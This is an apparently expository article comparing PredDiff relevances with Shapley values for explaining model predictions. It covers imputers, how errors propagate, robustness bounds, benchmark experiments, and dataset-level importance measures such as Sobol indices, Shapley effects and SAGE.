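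$$\min_{\varphi_0, \dots, \varphi_n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} k(S) \Bigl(\varphi_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \varphi_j - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight k(S) is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces φ₀ to equal v(∅) and the scores to add up to the right total, which is 70 in the price model. The two single-feature sets have equal weights, so the regression minimises (φ_size − 30)² + (φ_location − 20)². The solution is 40 and 30, the Shapley values. Each score is 10 higher than the worth of that feature alone because no additive rule can reproduce the interaction.

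PredDiff relevances solve a regression of the same form that uses only the full set and the n sets with one feature missing. This gives n + 1 equations for n + 1 unknowns, so the fit is exact. In the price model, the constant becomes 80 instead of 100, and the scores are 50 and 40. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) likewise describe leave-one-out scores and Shapley values as special cases of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a weighted regression to the model's outputs on altered inputs. They use "leave-one-out" for removing a single feature, whichever distribution supplies the replacements.

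With many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of feature sets. Blücher and colleagues give a lower bound of nl calls for KernelSHAP, the same order as PredDiff needs to score every feature. PredDiff has a clearer advantage when only a few features need scores, because KernelSHAP's regression has to estimate the values for all features together. Sampling can also estimate one Shapley value without the others, but each difference then needs two calls.

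Researchers have since made the regression more efficient. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, describe two improvements. Paired sampling always includes the complement of each sampled set, which reduces the variance. The second improvement concerns the weights. Standard KernelSHAP weights a set by how often the sampler happened to draw it, so two sets of the same size can get different weights by chance. If p_S is the probability of drawing S and L is the number of draws, the corrected weight is proportional to

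$$\frac{p_S}{1 - (1 - p_S)^L}$$

which is the same for all sampled sets of the same size. In extensive numerical experiments by Lars Olsen and Martin Jullum, the combination matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with only 5% to 50% of the sets.

A KernelSHAP run can often supply the PredDiff relevances as well. The sampler draws very small and very large sets most often. With 20 features, it draws a set with exactly one feature missing about 15% of the time, so 1,000 draws will almost certainly include all 20 such sets. PredDiff needs only the worths of these sets and the prediction. A user who has already computed Shapley values this way can therefore compare the two methods without evaluating the model again.

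### Imputers

The call counts leave out the work of producing good replacements. Blücher and colleagues use or describe five imputers:

- The training-set imputer copies values from randomly chosen training cases. It ignores the known features, so it samples from the marginal distribution. Their version fills each missing segment of an image from a different training image, which also breaks the dependence between missing segments.
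- The Gaussian imputer fits a multivariate normal distribution to the data and samples the missing features from it, given the known ones.
- The Mahalanobis imputer also uses training cases, but gives more weight to those that resemble the instance in its known features.
- A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress inputs and reconstruct them. As an imputer, it reconstructs the image repeatedly, and after each pass the procedure restores the known pixels. The missing region gradually comes to fit its surroundings.
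- The colour histogram imputer fills a region of a photograph with a single colour, chosen at random from the colours in the same photograph.

Zintgraf and colleagues' method for image patches is a local version of the Gaussian imputer, since it conditions only on the surrounding patch.

For the Gaussian imputer, let K be the known features and U the missing ones, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The missing features then have the conditional mean

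$$\mu_U + \Sigma_{UK}\,\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\,(x_K - \mu_K)$$

PredDiff needs n such calculations, one for each missing feature, while the full Shapley sum needs one for every set. The Mahalanobis imputer replaces the formula with a weighted average over the training cases x⁽ⁱ⁾:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f\bigl(x_S, x^{(i)}_{N \setminus S}\bigr)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{D_S(x, x^{(i)})^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr)$$

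Here D_S is a distance between the two cases' known features that accounts for correlations among those features, and σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, warn that matching many features leaves few similar cases. This affects PredDiff most, because it always matches all the features but one. With 1,000 training cases and 20 independent, fair binary features, about 500 cases match the instance on any one feature, but the expected number that match on 19 is 0.002. Raising σ gives less similar cases more weight, until the imputer weights all cases equally and becomes a training-set imputer. Blücher and colleagues used the Mahalanobis imputer for their mortality model, which had 79 features, so the imputer had to match 78 at a time.

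### Filling in one feature or most of them

Imputers that generate new values have an easier task with PredDiff than with Shapley values, because PredDiff usually needs fewer features filled in at once. An imputer can use the neighbours of one missing region in a photograph to infer what probably belongs there, but if most of the photograph is missing, it has to invent objects consistent with the few remaining fragments. Blücher and colleagues illustrate this with a bird photograph divided into 46 superpixels (small regions of similar colour). They use the colour histogram imputer to fill in one superpixel, then three, then a quarter, half and three quarters of the image. As more is filled in, the model has to classify inputs less like real photographs, and they note that a typical set in the Shapley sum covers half of the features.

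Shapley values also depend on feature sets of every size. Just before a feature is added, the number of missing features, including that one, is equally likely to be anything from 1 to n. With 50 superpixels, sets with at most five missing therefore get only 10% of the Shapley weight.

One can also estimate conditional worths without artificial inputs by training a second model to predict the output of f from the features in S alone. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction that minimises the mean squared error. Training requires only real cases and the predictions of f on them. Olsen and colleagues describe training a separate model for each set, or a single model for all sets in which a special value marks the missing features. PredDiff would need only n separate models.

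Olsen and colleagues recommend parametric methods, such as the Gaussian imputer, if the user can specify the data distribution almost correctly. Otherwise, they recommend a generative imputer or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Regressions often take longer to train than imputers but then produce explanations faster. Olsen and colleagues tested these methods on tabular data with conditional Shapley values, so their results don't show which method is best for PredDiff's large sets of known features.

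### How errors in the worths affect the scores

If the estimated worth of a coalition S is off by ε(S), the PredDiff relevance of j is off by −ε(N∖{j}), because v(N) is the model's prediction and has no imputation error. The Shapley value of j is off by the weighted average of ε(S ∪ {j}) − ε(S) over the coalitions S that exclude j. This average includes many more errors, but they can cancel.

Some imputation errors cancel completely in the Shapley values. Suppose an imputer overestimates the two single-feature worths in the price model by 5 each, so that they become 135 and 125. The PredDiff relevances fall from 50 and 40 to 45 and 35, but the Shapley values stay at 40 and 30. The Shapley values are unchanged whenever the error depends only on the number of missing features and both v(N) and v(∅) are exact. By linearity, the errors add their own Shapley values to the true ones. These added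 values are equal by symmetry and sum to zero by completeness, so each is zero.

Errors specific to certain sets don't cancel in this way. If an artefact in a three-feature model raises the worth by 6 when only the first feature is known, that feature's Shapley value rises by 2 and the other two fall by 1 each. PredDiff never uses this worth, so its scores don't change. The difficulty of filling in most of an image is therefore a serious problem for Shapley values if the network reacts to particular artefacts, but a smaller problem if the network just becomes less confident as more of the image is missing.

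PredDiff relevances are also sensitive to imputer error when another feature nearly duplicates the removed one. For the model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, an imputer that uses a correlation of 0.8 instead of the true 0.9 raises the conditional relevance of x₁ at (1, 1) from 0.1 to 0.2. The Shapley value rises only from 0.55 to 0.6. Its absolute error is half as large because it averages two terms and only one contains the error. Its relative error is much smaller because the score is also larger.

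### Robustness bounds

Lin and colleagues bound how far the scores can move if the instance or the model changes slightly. Their bounds treat the scores as a list of n numbers and measure the length of its change in the usual Euclidean sense. If no worth changes by more than δ, the scores change by at most

$$2\sqrt{n}\,\delta$$

under both PredDiff and the Shapley value. The reason is that each score is a weighted average of some worths minus a weighted average of others, so it can change by at most 2δ.

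PredDiff and Shapley values share this bound, but in the price model only PredDiff can reach it for both features at once. If v(N) rises by 5 and the two single-feature worths fall by 5, both PredDiff relevances rise by 10. The Shapley values can't both rise by 10, because their sum equals v(N) − v(∅), which can rise by at most 10.

A second bound multiplies the Euclidean length of the change in all 2ⁿ worths by a factor that depends on the method. The factor is √(n + 1) for PredDiff and √(2/n) for the Shapley value. With 20 features, these are 4.6 and 0.32. The Shapley value has the lowest factor among rules that satisfy completeness and keep each score between the feature's smallest and largest changes in worth. Among the semivalues, PredDiff has the highest factor and the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's changes in worth over all sets with equal weight, has the lowest.

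PredDiff's factor is high because v(N) appears in every relevance. When only the imputer introduces error, v(N) is exact and the factor falls to 1. The Shapley value's factor is low, but the length of the change includes all the worths. If each of the roughly one million worths of a 20-feature model changes by δ, the length is 1,024δ and the second bound is 324δ, much looser than the first bound of 8.9δ. Lin and colleagues therefore use the first bound for small changes to the instance or the model, and it gives no reason to prefer either method.

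The choice of distribution changes their results. Let L be the largest rate at which the model's output can change with its input, and B the largest absolute value of the output. With marginal or baseline removal, moving the instance changes each worth by at most L times the distance moved. With conditional removal, the replacements can change too, so L becomes L + 2BM, where M limits how quickly the conditional distribution can change. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, M is 1.54, which adds 3.1 to L for a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1. At a correlation of 0.99, the increase is 10.

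When the model changes instead, conditional removal gives the stronger guarantee. Its bound depends only on how much the two models differ on inputs that can occur, while the marginal bound depends on their differences on all inputs. For instance, adding the hidden term 10(x₁ − x₂)² from the section on correlated features leaves the conditional bound at zero.

In experiments with logistic regression, Lin and colleagues confirmed that conditional removal was more robust to such changes. They also found that training neural networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights, made Shapley values more stable under small input changes. They describe their bounds as conservative because the bounds cover the worst case over all inputs.

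### PredDiff and Shapley values on handwritten digits

Blücher and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their network had hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 units and classified 97.8% of the digits correctly. They calibrated it with temperature scaling and divided each image into about 50 superpixels. Both methods used the same variational autoencoder and 600 model calls per attribution, so each method needed about 30,000 calls to score every superpixel of one digit.

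The heatmaps for randomly selected digits agreed qualitatively, and did so again with the training-set imputer. Blücher and colleagues judged the agreement by eye and did not quantify it. In two of the digits they discuss, a four and a five, PredDiff highlighted the characteristic white space where a stroke would suggest a different digit.

The researchers computed the Shapley estimates with their own program, which samples sets of features. They note that Shapley estimators usually draw a single replacement per set. When worths are logarithmic, this averages logarithms, while PredDiff takes the logarithm of an average. If their program followed this convention, the two methods used slightly different worths even though they shared an imputer.

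A second experiment measured how quickly each method converged. It used 50 random test images and the training-set imputer, with a reference heatmap computed for each method from 1,200 calls. It then compared heatmaps from fewer calls with this reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two heatmaps have the same pattern. PredDiff came close to its reference within 50 calls, while the Shapley values hadn't fully converged at 600. The results for interactions were similar.

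In the experiment, PredDiff was much more precise for a given number of calls, but the Shapley curve understates the accuracy of the Shapley estimates. A reference from 1,200 calls is noisy, so even a perfect heatmap would have a similarity below 1. Suppose the squared length of the noise is half that of the signal at 1,200 calls, and therefore equal to it at 600. An independent heatmap from 600 calls would then have an expected similarity of about 0.58 to the reference, but 0.71 to the true Shapley values. This hardly affects PredDiff, because its reference is already stable. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley baseline is noisy and that fast convergence doesn't show that the scores are good.

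The result also depends on the estimator. For an additive model with shared replacements, sampled Shapley values would have been about as precise as PredDiff attributions, so the gap must come from interactions among superpixels, separate draws for each set, or both. Blücher and colleagues didn't test KernelSHAP, and the corrected weights came later. A saving of 50% to 95% over standard KernelSHAP would narrow the gap, but the saving over their program could be different.

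The 2022 comparison of PredDiff and Shapley values used a custom Shapley program so that both methods could use the same conditional or marginal imputer. The shapr package, which also works from Python, now offers several ways to estimate conditional worths, runs calculations in parallel and stops when the scores have converged. Jullum and colleagues note that almost all other packages still compute only marginal Shapley values.

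### A test with a known answer

To test whether the scores were correct, not just stable, Blücher and colleagues constructed a function of 25 normally distributed features, all correlated at 0.3. The function added up the squares of ten randomly chosen features and the products of 20 random pairs among those ten, plus weak random noise from the remaining pairs. The task was to identify the ten features and the 20 pairs from the absolute values of the scores. They repeated the test three times with 200 instances each.

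The measures of success were the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a relevant feature scores higher than an irrelevant one, and average precision. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5.

| | Area, 10 calls | Area, 600 calls | Precision, 10 calls | Precision, 600 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PredDiff, features** | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| **Shapley, features** | 0.567 | 0.801 | 0.473 | 0.755 |
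| **PredDiff, pairs** | 0.726 | 0.717 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| **Shapley, pairs** | 0.496 | 0.564 | 0.066 | 0.087 |

PredDiff did better in every comparison, and its results with ten calls were better than the Shapley results with 600. Random guessing among all 300 possible pairs would give an average precision of 0.067, so the Shapley interaction index found almost nothing at either budget. PredDiff found the pairs more often than chance, but far from reliably. Extra calls hardly improved its results, so sampling noise was not its main limitation.

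The function contains 20 products and the area is 0.925, so Blücher and colleagues are wrong to write that PredDiff perfectly recovers the relevant features because the function is additive. One reason the area falls 0.075 short of 1 may be that a relevant feature can have near-zero relevance at a particular instance. With independent features, this happens when a feature equals 1 and the values of its partners sum to zero, because its square is then at its average and the products sum to zero.

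The test can also favour PredDiff because a feature counts as relevant only if the function uses it. Shapley values with conditional replacements also credit unused features. When an unused feature with the value x is added first in this test, it changes the expected output by 2.7(x² − 1). For a used feature in an average number of pairs, the change is 4.45(x² − 1). Even exact conditional Shapley values would therefore fail to separate the two groups. Marginal replacements would remove this problem. The Shapley values improved greatly between ten and 600 calls, which shows that sampling noise also reduced their accuracy.

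### Masking, deleting and marginalising words

Fumagalli and colleagues tested a language model on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The full effect of "but" was positive, like its Shapley value and unlike its pure effect. However, the test doesn't include PredDiff in the strict sense, because the researchers removed words by replacing them with the mask token, a symbol that marks a blank for the model.

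This makes the full effect a form of occlusion. It also reduces the number of model calls. If each of the eight words is one token, the full effects need nine calls, while exact Shapley values need 256. The mask isn't neutral, because the classifier, a version of DistilBERT fine-tuned on film reviews, gave a completely masked sentence the positive baseline score of about 0.54. The pure effects measure what each word adds to this baseline.

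Deleting a word is another option, but it shortens the sentence and moves the later words. Deleting "bad", for example, leaves "The acting was but the movie enjoyable", which is ungrammatical. Marginalisation keeps the sentence intact by averaging the model's predictions over words that could fill the gap, such as "good", "wooden" or "superb". Blücher and colleagues note that language-processing researchers have used this form of PredDiff under the name input marginalisation.

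The choice could easily change the score of "but". Masking the word removes the contrast between the two halves of the sentence, while a language model filling the gap might mostly produce "yet" or "though". These words preserve the contrast, so the average prediction would stay close to the original and "but" would have a small PredDiff relevance.

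## Importance over a whole dataset

A hospital that wants to know which tests are worth running needs to know how much each feature matters across all its patients. Averaging the patients' individual scores doesn't answer this. Over the whole data distribution, every conditional worth has the same average, whichever features S contains:

$$E\bigl[E[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr] = E[f(X)]$$

Both scores are built from differences between worths, so both average to zero over the dataset for every feature. In the price model, the relevance of size is 50 for a large central flat, −50 for a small central flat, 10 for a large flat in the outskirts, and −10 for a small flat in the outskirts.

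Marginal scores can have a nonzero average if the features are correlated, but this average doesn't measure importance either. With two standard normal features whose correlation is 0.9, each feature's average score is 0.9 if the model multiplies them and zero if it adds them. A dataset-level measure therefore has to use absolute values or squares, or compare the predictions with actual outcomes using a loss function.

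### Squared relevances and the total Sobol index

If all the other features stay fixed, the mean square of j's conditional relevance is the variance that j still causes. Averaging over the data gives

$$E\bigl[PD_j^2\bigr] = E\Bigl[\bigl(f(X) - E[f(X) \mid X_{N \setminus \{j\}}]\bigr)^2\Bigr] = E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{N \setminus \{j\}})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the unnormalised total Sobol index of j, a measure from sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. Dividing this index by the variance of the prediction gives the usual normalised index. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) includes the mean squared difference among several forms of the index.

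The mean square is (2,500 + 2,500 + 100 + 100)/4 = 1,300 for size and 800 for location. These two indices sum to 2,100, which is more than the price's variance of 1,700, so they count part of the variance twice.

If each relevance is estimated from l draws, sampling noise inflates the mean square by a factor of 1 + 1/l. Multiplying by l/(l + 1) removes this bias, which for a single draw means halving the result. One draw per case is therefore enough to estimate the index over a large dataset, but the explanation of any one case would be very noisy.

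### Shapley effects

Art Owen proposed in 2014 to divide the variance itself with the Shapley formula. The worth of a set is then the variance that its features explain:

$$V(S) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr)$$

The Shapley values of this game are the Shapley effects. They add up to the variance of the prediction, and they are never negative because learning another feature's value can't reduce the explained variance.

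Adding j last increases V by V(N) − V(N∖{j}), the total Sobol index. The mean squared PredDiff relevance is therefore one term of the Shapley effect, with weight 1/n, just as a single relevance is one term of a Shapley value. Adding j first increases V by V({j}), the first-order Sobol index. The first-order index, the Shapley effect and the total index are, respectively, the pure, partial and full effects of this game.

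Shapley effects differ from averaged squared Shapley values. The former apply the Shapley formula to variances, while the latter apply it to each prediction and then square the results. For independent features, every measure is a weighted sum of the variances of the functional ANOVA components. In the price model, these variances are 900 for size, 400 for location and 400 for their interaction:

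| | Weight of a component with T features | Size | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First-order index** | 1 for a single feature, otherwise 0 | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |
| **Mean squared Shapley value** | 1/T² | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| **Shapley effect** | 1/T | 1,100 | 600 | 1,700 |
| **Total index** | 1 | 1,300 | 800 | 2,100 |

The weights also imply Owen's ordering for independent features, in which the first-order index is at most the Shapley effect, which is at most the total index. All three are equal if the feature has no interactions.

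### How correlation reverses the order

Take f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the prediction is 3.8. Given only x₁, the expected prediction is 1.9x₁, with variance 1.9² = 3.61. Learning x₂ as well explains the remaining 0.19. The features are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley effect of 1.9.

| Correlation | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
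| **First-order index, each** | 0.01 | 1 | 3.61 |
| **Shapley effect, each** | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| **Total index, each** | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 |
| **Variance of the prediction** | 0.2 | 2 | 3.8 |

At a correlation of 0.9, either feature alone explains 95% of the variance, but removing either one loses only 5%. The order stays the same at −0.9 because the features mostly cancel, so knowing one of them reveals little about the sum.

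Iooss and Prieur (2017) derive the general condition for two normal features in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. If a and b are the features' coefficients multiplied by their standard deviations, the order reverses when

$$\rho\Bigl(\rho\,\frac{a^2 + b^2}{2} + ab\Bigr) > 0$$

For a = 1 and b = 2, this happens at every positive correlation and also at correlations below −0.8.

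The Shapley effect is always halfway between the first-order and total indices when there are two features, but it can lie outside that range when there are three. Iooss and Prieur use the model x₁ + x₂x₃, where x₁ and x₃ are correlated and x₂ is independent of both. With unit variances and a correlation of 0.7, x₃ has a first-order index of 0.49, a total index of 0.51 and a Shapley effect of 0.58. The most that x₃ contributes is 1.49, when x₂ is known and x₁ isn't, because it then determines the product x₂x₃ and also helps to predict x₁. Neither index takes this contribution into account.

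*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that Sobol indices can't be interpreted as shares of the variance when the inputs are dependent. Owen and Prieur (2016) recommend Shapley effects for this case in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. They compare these effects with an extension of functional ANOVA that can assign negative importance and excludes many distributions, including correlated normal ones. The extension also fails if some combinations of input values never occur, as in their example of a sea turtle model with one feature for being male and another for bearing eggs.

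These objections don't apply to the total index, which is never negative and requires only that the prediction have finite variance. The advantage of Shapley effects over mean squared relevances is that Shapley effects add up to the prediction's variance.

### Credit for unused features

Like conditional Shapley values, Shapley effects can credit features the model doesn't use. For the model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, Owen and Prieur find effects of 1 − ρ²/2 for x₁ and ρ²/2 for x₂, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. When ρ is 0.9 and the total variance is 1, x₂ gets an effect of 0.405, even though its total index is zero.

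In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, Cho and Joseph (2026) call this a serious issue. They build on the proportional marginal effects of Herin and colleagues. With two features, these effects divide the variance in proportion to the total indices, which is the same as rescaling the mean squared PredDiff relevances to sum to the variance. When the model uses only x₁, the scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for the other feature. With more features, the method averages over the orders in which features are added, as the Shapley value does, but weights the orders unequally, depending on the total indices.

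Cho and Joseph illustrate the difference with the function x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9 and x₂ is independent. The Shapley effect of x₃ is 20% of the variance despite its tiny coefficient, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.00005%. Computing proportional marginal effects requires the indices of all subsets, so it takes more computation than PredDiff. Cho and Joseph reduce the computation by first selecting the features that seem to matter and computing scores only for those.

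### From variance to predictive loss

The measures so far describe how much the prediction varies, whether or not it is accurate. Two other measures compare the prediction with the actual outcome Y. Conditional feature importance replaces one feature with a random draw from its conditional distribution and measures how much the expected loss rises. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, defines the worth of a set of features as the reduction in expected loss from knowing them, and computes the Shapley values of that game.

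Let L(S) be the expected squared loss when the model averages out the features outside S. Conditional feature importance is then

$$L(N \setminus \{j\}) - L(N) + E\bigl[PD_j^2\bigr]$$

The first two terms are the last change in the SAGE game. The third is noise added to the prediction by using one random replacement instead of an average. If the model predicts the exact conditional mean of Y, the conditional SAGE values equal the Shapley effects, and the last change in the SAGE game equals the total Sobol index. Conditional feature importance is then twice that index. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) likewise attributes the factor of two to comparing two random realisations.

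Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that measures with the same theoretical target are comparable even if one requires retraining and another only alters the inputs. Their list of equivalent forms mistakenly includes the expected variance of Y given the other features, which exceeds the index by the variance of the noise in Y.

The equivalence also depends on the quality of the model. Suppose the outcome is x₁, but a poorly trained model returns x₁ + x₂, where both features are independent and standard normal. The measures disagree completely about x₂:

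- its mean squared relevance is 1, because the model relies on it;
- its SAGE value is −1, because averaging it out removes all the error;
- its conditional feature importance is 0, because a random replacement is exactly as harmful as the original value.

For classifiers, signed scores don't average to zero when each case is scored in bits for its true class. If the probabilities are correct, the average relevance is the expected information that j adds to the other features. For the two signs of a disease, this is 0.18 bits per sign. Averaging the Shapley values for the true class instead gives the SAGE value with logarithmic loss, which is 0.23 bits per sign.

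Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that a measure should be zero exactly when a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the others. The total index and conditional feature importance meet this condition under their assumptions, but conditional SAGE doesn't. In their simulation, two normal features had a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depended on only one. Across 100 repetitions with gradient boosting and 10,000 samples, conditional SAGE also assigned importance to the other. With an exact model, that feature's share would be 0.6²/2 = 18%. Marginal SAGE meets the condition because a well-trained model ignores such a feature.

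SAGE is also harder to estimate. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the error in a SAGE estimate combines the errors of the restricted models for all feature subsets, whereas retraining without one feature involves only one restricted model.

### Mortality risk in a health survey

Blücher and colleagues computed dataset-level PredDiff scores for their mortality model, a random forest that predicts the logarithm of relative mortality risk. They trained it on NHANES, a US health survey. The data cover 79 features of 14,407 people. Each feature's score is its mean absolute relevance over the test set.

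Age ranked first, followed by systolic blood pressure, sex, alkaline phosphatase (an enzyme measured in blood) and sedimentation rate (a sign of inflammation). An earlier SHAP analysis gave the same top three, but with sex ahead of blood pressure. Blücher and colleagues compared only these three positions and did not recompute the SHAP ranking with their own forest and imputer, so the difference in order could come from the attribution method, the model or the way of removing features.

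The ranking could also depend on whether relevances are averaged as absolute values or as squares. A feature with a relevance of ±10 for 4% of people and zero for everyone else has a mean absolute relevance of 0.4 and a mean square of 4. A feature with a relevance of ±1 for everyone scores 1 on both measures. The second feature ranks higher by mean absolute relevance, but the first ranks higher by mean square, and so by the total Sobol index.

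### Choosing a dataset-level measure

Reyero Lobo and colleagues advise choosing the theoretical quantity before the estimator. Their example is a model of house prices in which floor area and the number of rooms overlap. Someone interested in what each feature adds on its own should discount the overlap, and could use the total index. The first-order index could suit someone looking for useful predictors, who might not want to discount it.

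In their guide, Fumagalli and colleagues first ask whether to explain one prediction or the model's general behaviour, and whether to score single features, groups or interactions. Their analysis of Californian house prices shows how much the treatment of interactions can matter. With marginal replacements, median income alone explained almost none of the variance of the model's predictions. It had a strong full effect through its interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude, but a ranking by first-order indices would have missed this effect.

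For selecting features, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the Shapley axioms don't guarantee a good subset, and cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. Reyero Lobo and colleagues favour the total index, but they assume that no feature is an exact function of the others. If two features are exact copies, both have a zero index, so an analyst who drops every feature with a zero index could lose the information they carry. Dropping one feature at a time and recomputing the indices after each removal avoids this.

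Iooss and Prieur instead take a Shapley effect near zero as a sign that a feature has no significant influence, either through interactions or correlations. This test is stricter because the total index is at most n times the Shapley effect. It would keep both copies if they matter, but it would also keep an unused feature that is correlated with a used one.
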